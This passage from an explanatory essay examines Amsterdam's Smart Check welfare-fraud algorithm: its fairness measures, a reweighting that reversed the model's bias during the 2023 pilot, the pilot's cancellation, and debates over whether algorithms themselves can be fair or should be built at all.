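The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the second measure and all other applicants on the other three. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

That is a reasonable aim, but applicants might well have wanted to dispute it. Going by the figures, 47% of these Dutch applicants and 60% of the others needed investigating. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure on its chosen measure to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in her application would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

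### The bias that changed direction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as likely as those with Western ones, and men 14% more likely than women. Unusually, the city then measured its caseworkers in the same way and found the opposite bias, with women and Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often.

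To correct the model, the engineers reweighted its training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. They did the reverse among applicants who had not needed investigating. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of wrong flags had grown. It also found that the model had become more biased against full-time parents, an effect the city had not checked for.

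The live pilot ran in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying those who warranted it.

The cutoff was probably too low. More than half the cases in the training data had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher cutoff would have led to fewer investigations, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' check during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. Data-protection law also kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so they had to rely on totals calculated by the city. The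 city could not reproduce all its earlier results exactly.

De Koning's team wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

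Caseworkers took over again, although the city's own analysis had found them biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

### Consulted, but unable to refuse

Amsterdam did well on Wong's publicity condition. It described Smart Check in a public register and gave journalists the code and several versions of the model. But the Algorithm Register's entry, *Researchworthiness*, shows the limits of publicity. It was written before the pilot's results, and says that the model assesses applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry is now marked "out of use", but those statements are still online.

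The city did less well on revision and appeals. Benefit recipients could change the list of variables but could not stop the project. This supports the view that participants should help govern a system as well as design it. It also weakens the argument that elections make participation unnecessary, since the elected council had no real chance to object either.

Expertise did not protect the city either, though the city had written its own *Fairness Handbook* in 2022, according to TUe's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026). The experts approved the project, the recipients distrusted it, and the pilot failed by the city's own standards. This doesn't prove that the recipients' judgement was better on every point, because stopping the software left the caseworkers' bias in place. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, replied that the group had always called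 the existing process discriminatory.

In October 2023, while Smart Check's future was undecided, the city's auditors advised the mayor and aldermen to decide for themselves whether algorithms were fair. The mayor and aldermen accepted this advice in *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). They promised to have high-risk algorithms submitted to them for approval, and to discuss with the city council how far bias could be ruled out and what that would involve. These changes move the decision from engineers to politicians, as Simons would want, but give benefit recipients no new power.

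### Is a fair algorithm a category error?

Narayanan thinks the effort to make algorithms fair rests on something like a category error, which means asking a question about the wrong kind of thing, such as what colour a number is. An algorithm has statistical properties, but we can learn little from them about what happens to people. In his view, fairness is a property only of the whole decision system, which includes the organisation, its staff, the people it judges and the society around them. He wants researchers to study how to design this "algorithmic bureaucracy".

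Much of what happened in Amsterdam supports him. The harm a wrong flag does to an applicant depends on what investigators may do to her and how long her payments are delayed, and the model includes neither. Under the pilot's rules, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it and a third made the final decision. The city could have changed any of these steps without changing the algorithm. Error rates would not have measured the recipients' main complaints, which were that benefits didn't keep up with prices, that they had to document every change in their lives, and that officials distrusted them.

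But error rates also helped to end the trial. Narayanan can accept this, because he regards fairness measures as warning signs that something may be wrong with the wider system. It is harder to reconcile with the idea of a category error. People sensibly call parts of a system unfair, such as an exam question that only children who have been skiing can answer, whatever the rest of the school is like. Narayanan also counts Amazon's résumé screener among the few cases that one can adequately understand as a discriminatory algorithm. These examples still allow the more modest claim that an unfair algorithm can make a system unfair, but a fair algorithm is not enough to make it fair.

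It is also unclear where the whole system ends. A spokesperson for Amsterdam said national welfare law "creates distrust" and requires cities to punish people. Even if a city can't call its welfare checks fair until parliament changes that law, its officials need a standard for the parts they control.

### Not building it

De Zwart, Amnesty International and some welfare recipients think governments should not use AI for decisions like these at all. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow it only under strict conditions. Amsterdam's executive said a ban was undesirable and unnecessary, partly because a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than staff.

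Deciding not to build Smart Check in 2019 would not have been neutral, because the caseworkers would have continued as before. But the city could also have measured and corrected the caseworkers' bias, or investigated fewer people. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, recalls a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people personally. Narayanan cites research by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, helping more people does more good than predicting more accurately who needs help most.

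De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants. Since July 2025, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, the city has used an algorithm to identify requests that qualify for relief from local taxes, and an employee makes the final decision. The algorithm can't find people who never apply. If it misses a request that qualifies, the applicant may wait longer for relief but won't be investigated as a result.
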